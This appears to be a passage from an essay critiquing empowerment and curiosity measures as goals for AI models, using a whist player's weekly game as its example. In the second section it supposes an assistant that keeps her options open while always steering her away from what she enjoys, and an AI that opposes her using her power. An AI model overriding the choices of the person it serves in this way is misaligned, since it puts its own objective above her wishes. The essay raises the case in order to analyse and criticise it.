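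Perhaps influence should be measured throughout the game, not just at the end of the evening. Myers and colleagues add up influence over time, so options during the game would count too. If a whist player could play any card in her hand, she would have 13 choices for the first card, 12 for the second, and so on, which comes to 32.5 bits over the whole hand. This gives whist some credit, but not for what makes it a good game. The rule that players must follow suit removes many of these choices, so dropping it would raise the score even though it would ruin the game. And because effective empowerment depends on what the player actually does, an expert who always played the single best card in each position would score zero, which is less than she would score by playing at random.

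### What the defenders can say

An assistant that maximises a whist player's options has a reason to protect her weekly game, because she would lose the option to play if the assistant let her friends drift away or filled every Thursday with classes. This protection is worth having, and it may be enough for an assistant that only removes obstacles. But the option counts the same whether or not she ever uses it. An assistant that also plans her week could therefore keep whist available every Thursday and always recommend a course instead. Charlie Steiner makes a similar objection in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that an AI whose only goal was for him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might lose it by doing so.

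Another defence is that people need play to keep their abilities. Somebody who never relaxed would probably become lonely and dull, and rats deprived of play fighting have lasting deficits. An assistant that plans far enough ahead would therefore schedule some play. This is plausible, but it justifies only as much play as people need to keep their abilities, and only until somebody finds a faster way to keep them. It also gives no reason for a man in a hospice, with a few weeks to live, to play cards.

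Cannell accepts part of the objection. He concedes that empowerment always favours long-term options, so an AI that maximised only empowerment would always choose them over short-term gains and, left unchecked, would want people to sacrifice constantly for the future. He does not think it would abolish fun, because he thinks much of fun comes from empowerment. He also argues that many apparent sacrifices are exchanges, as when somebody spends money on a night out with friends and gains social influence. His example of a real sacrifice is an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

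On this account, whist with friends is easier to justify than solitaire. But if friendship counts only for the influence it brings, a more useful social engagement could displace whist, just as the drill could displace solitaire. Dinner with a well-connected stranger might bring her more influence than another Thursday game with three people who already like her, though she would still be right to hesitate before cancelling it.

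Cannell proposes modeling short-term pleasures separately. The AI would learn from people what they value in the near future and use empowerment for the distant future, where their wishes are hardest to predict. He also suggests matching the AI's preference for the future over the present to a person's own. This combination is far more reasonable than pure empowerment, and it might work well in practice. But the AI would value the evening of cards because it had learned what she enjoys, rather than because it had counted her options.

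Byrnes, commenting on the same essay, objects that people want fun as an end in itself, so an AI that pursues only their empowerment has a different goal for them than they have for themselves. Cannell can answer that his mixed design avoids this problem. But he still has to say how the AI should divide an evening between the design's two parts, and the empowerment formula doesn't determine that.

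### Curiosity and chosen activities

Learning progress has an advantage over empowerment because it depends on what happens during an activity, not on the situation the activity leaves behind. But it would still rank the bicycle course above whist once the woman had mastered the game. The drill also remains a problem, because it would produce the same total learning progress sooner. An assistant that maximised its user's learning progress would keep replacing her favourite games as she got good at them.

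Information gain also fails to capture the value of an evening's play for a longtime card player if it measures what she learns about the rules or her friends' habits. If it also counts learning who holds the ace of spades, an evening of throwing dice could score just as well. Melnikoff and colleagues' theory of flow looks more promising, because two evenly matched pairs can keep each other in suspense for decades. But people can also be absorbed in a slot machine, so measuring absorption would not settle how good an evening was.

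A more direct solution is to credit the activities people choose for themselves. Most formulas score states, which makes it hard to describe an activity, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* defines goals over whole histories, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. An evening of whist played by the rules could be such a goal. A measure that counted how many of these goals a person could reach would include the game, but only as an option. Being able to play would add one to the count, the same as being able to stand still for an hour, and actually playing would add nothing more.

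If the measure instead gave her credit for doing what she had chosen to do, it would no longer count options, because removing alternatives she would never have used would not change her credit. If the town cancels three lectures she had no intention of attending, the number of things she can do falls from 32 to 29 and her empowerment falls from 5 bits to 4.86, but the credit for her evening of whist stays the same.

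Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually forms beliefs about what a person wants and gives likelier goals more weight. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to play whist and a 10 per cent chance for each of three lectures. One plan guarantees the whist and rules out the lectures, and the other guarantees the lectures and rules out the whist. The lecture plan wins by three to one if all goals count equally, but the whist plan wins by 0.7 to 0.3 if goals are weighted by likelihood.

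The more the robot learns about a card player, the less the number of goals matters, until it is helping her do what she wants. It would then be a good assistant to her. But to value the game properly, it would have to work out that she wants to play, and empowerment was used to avoid guessing what people want.
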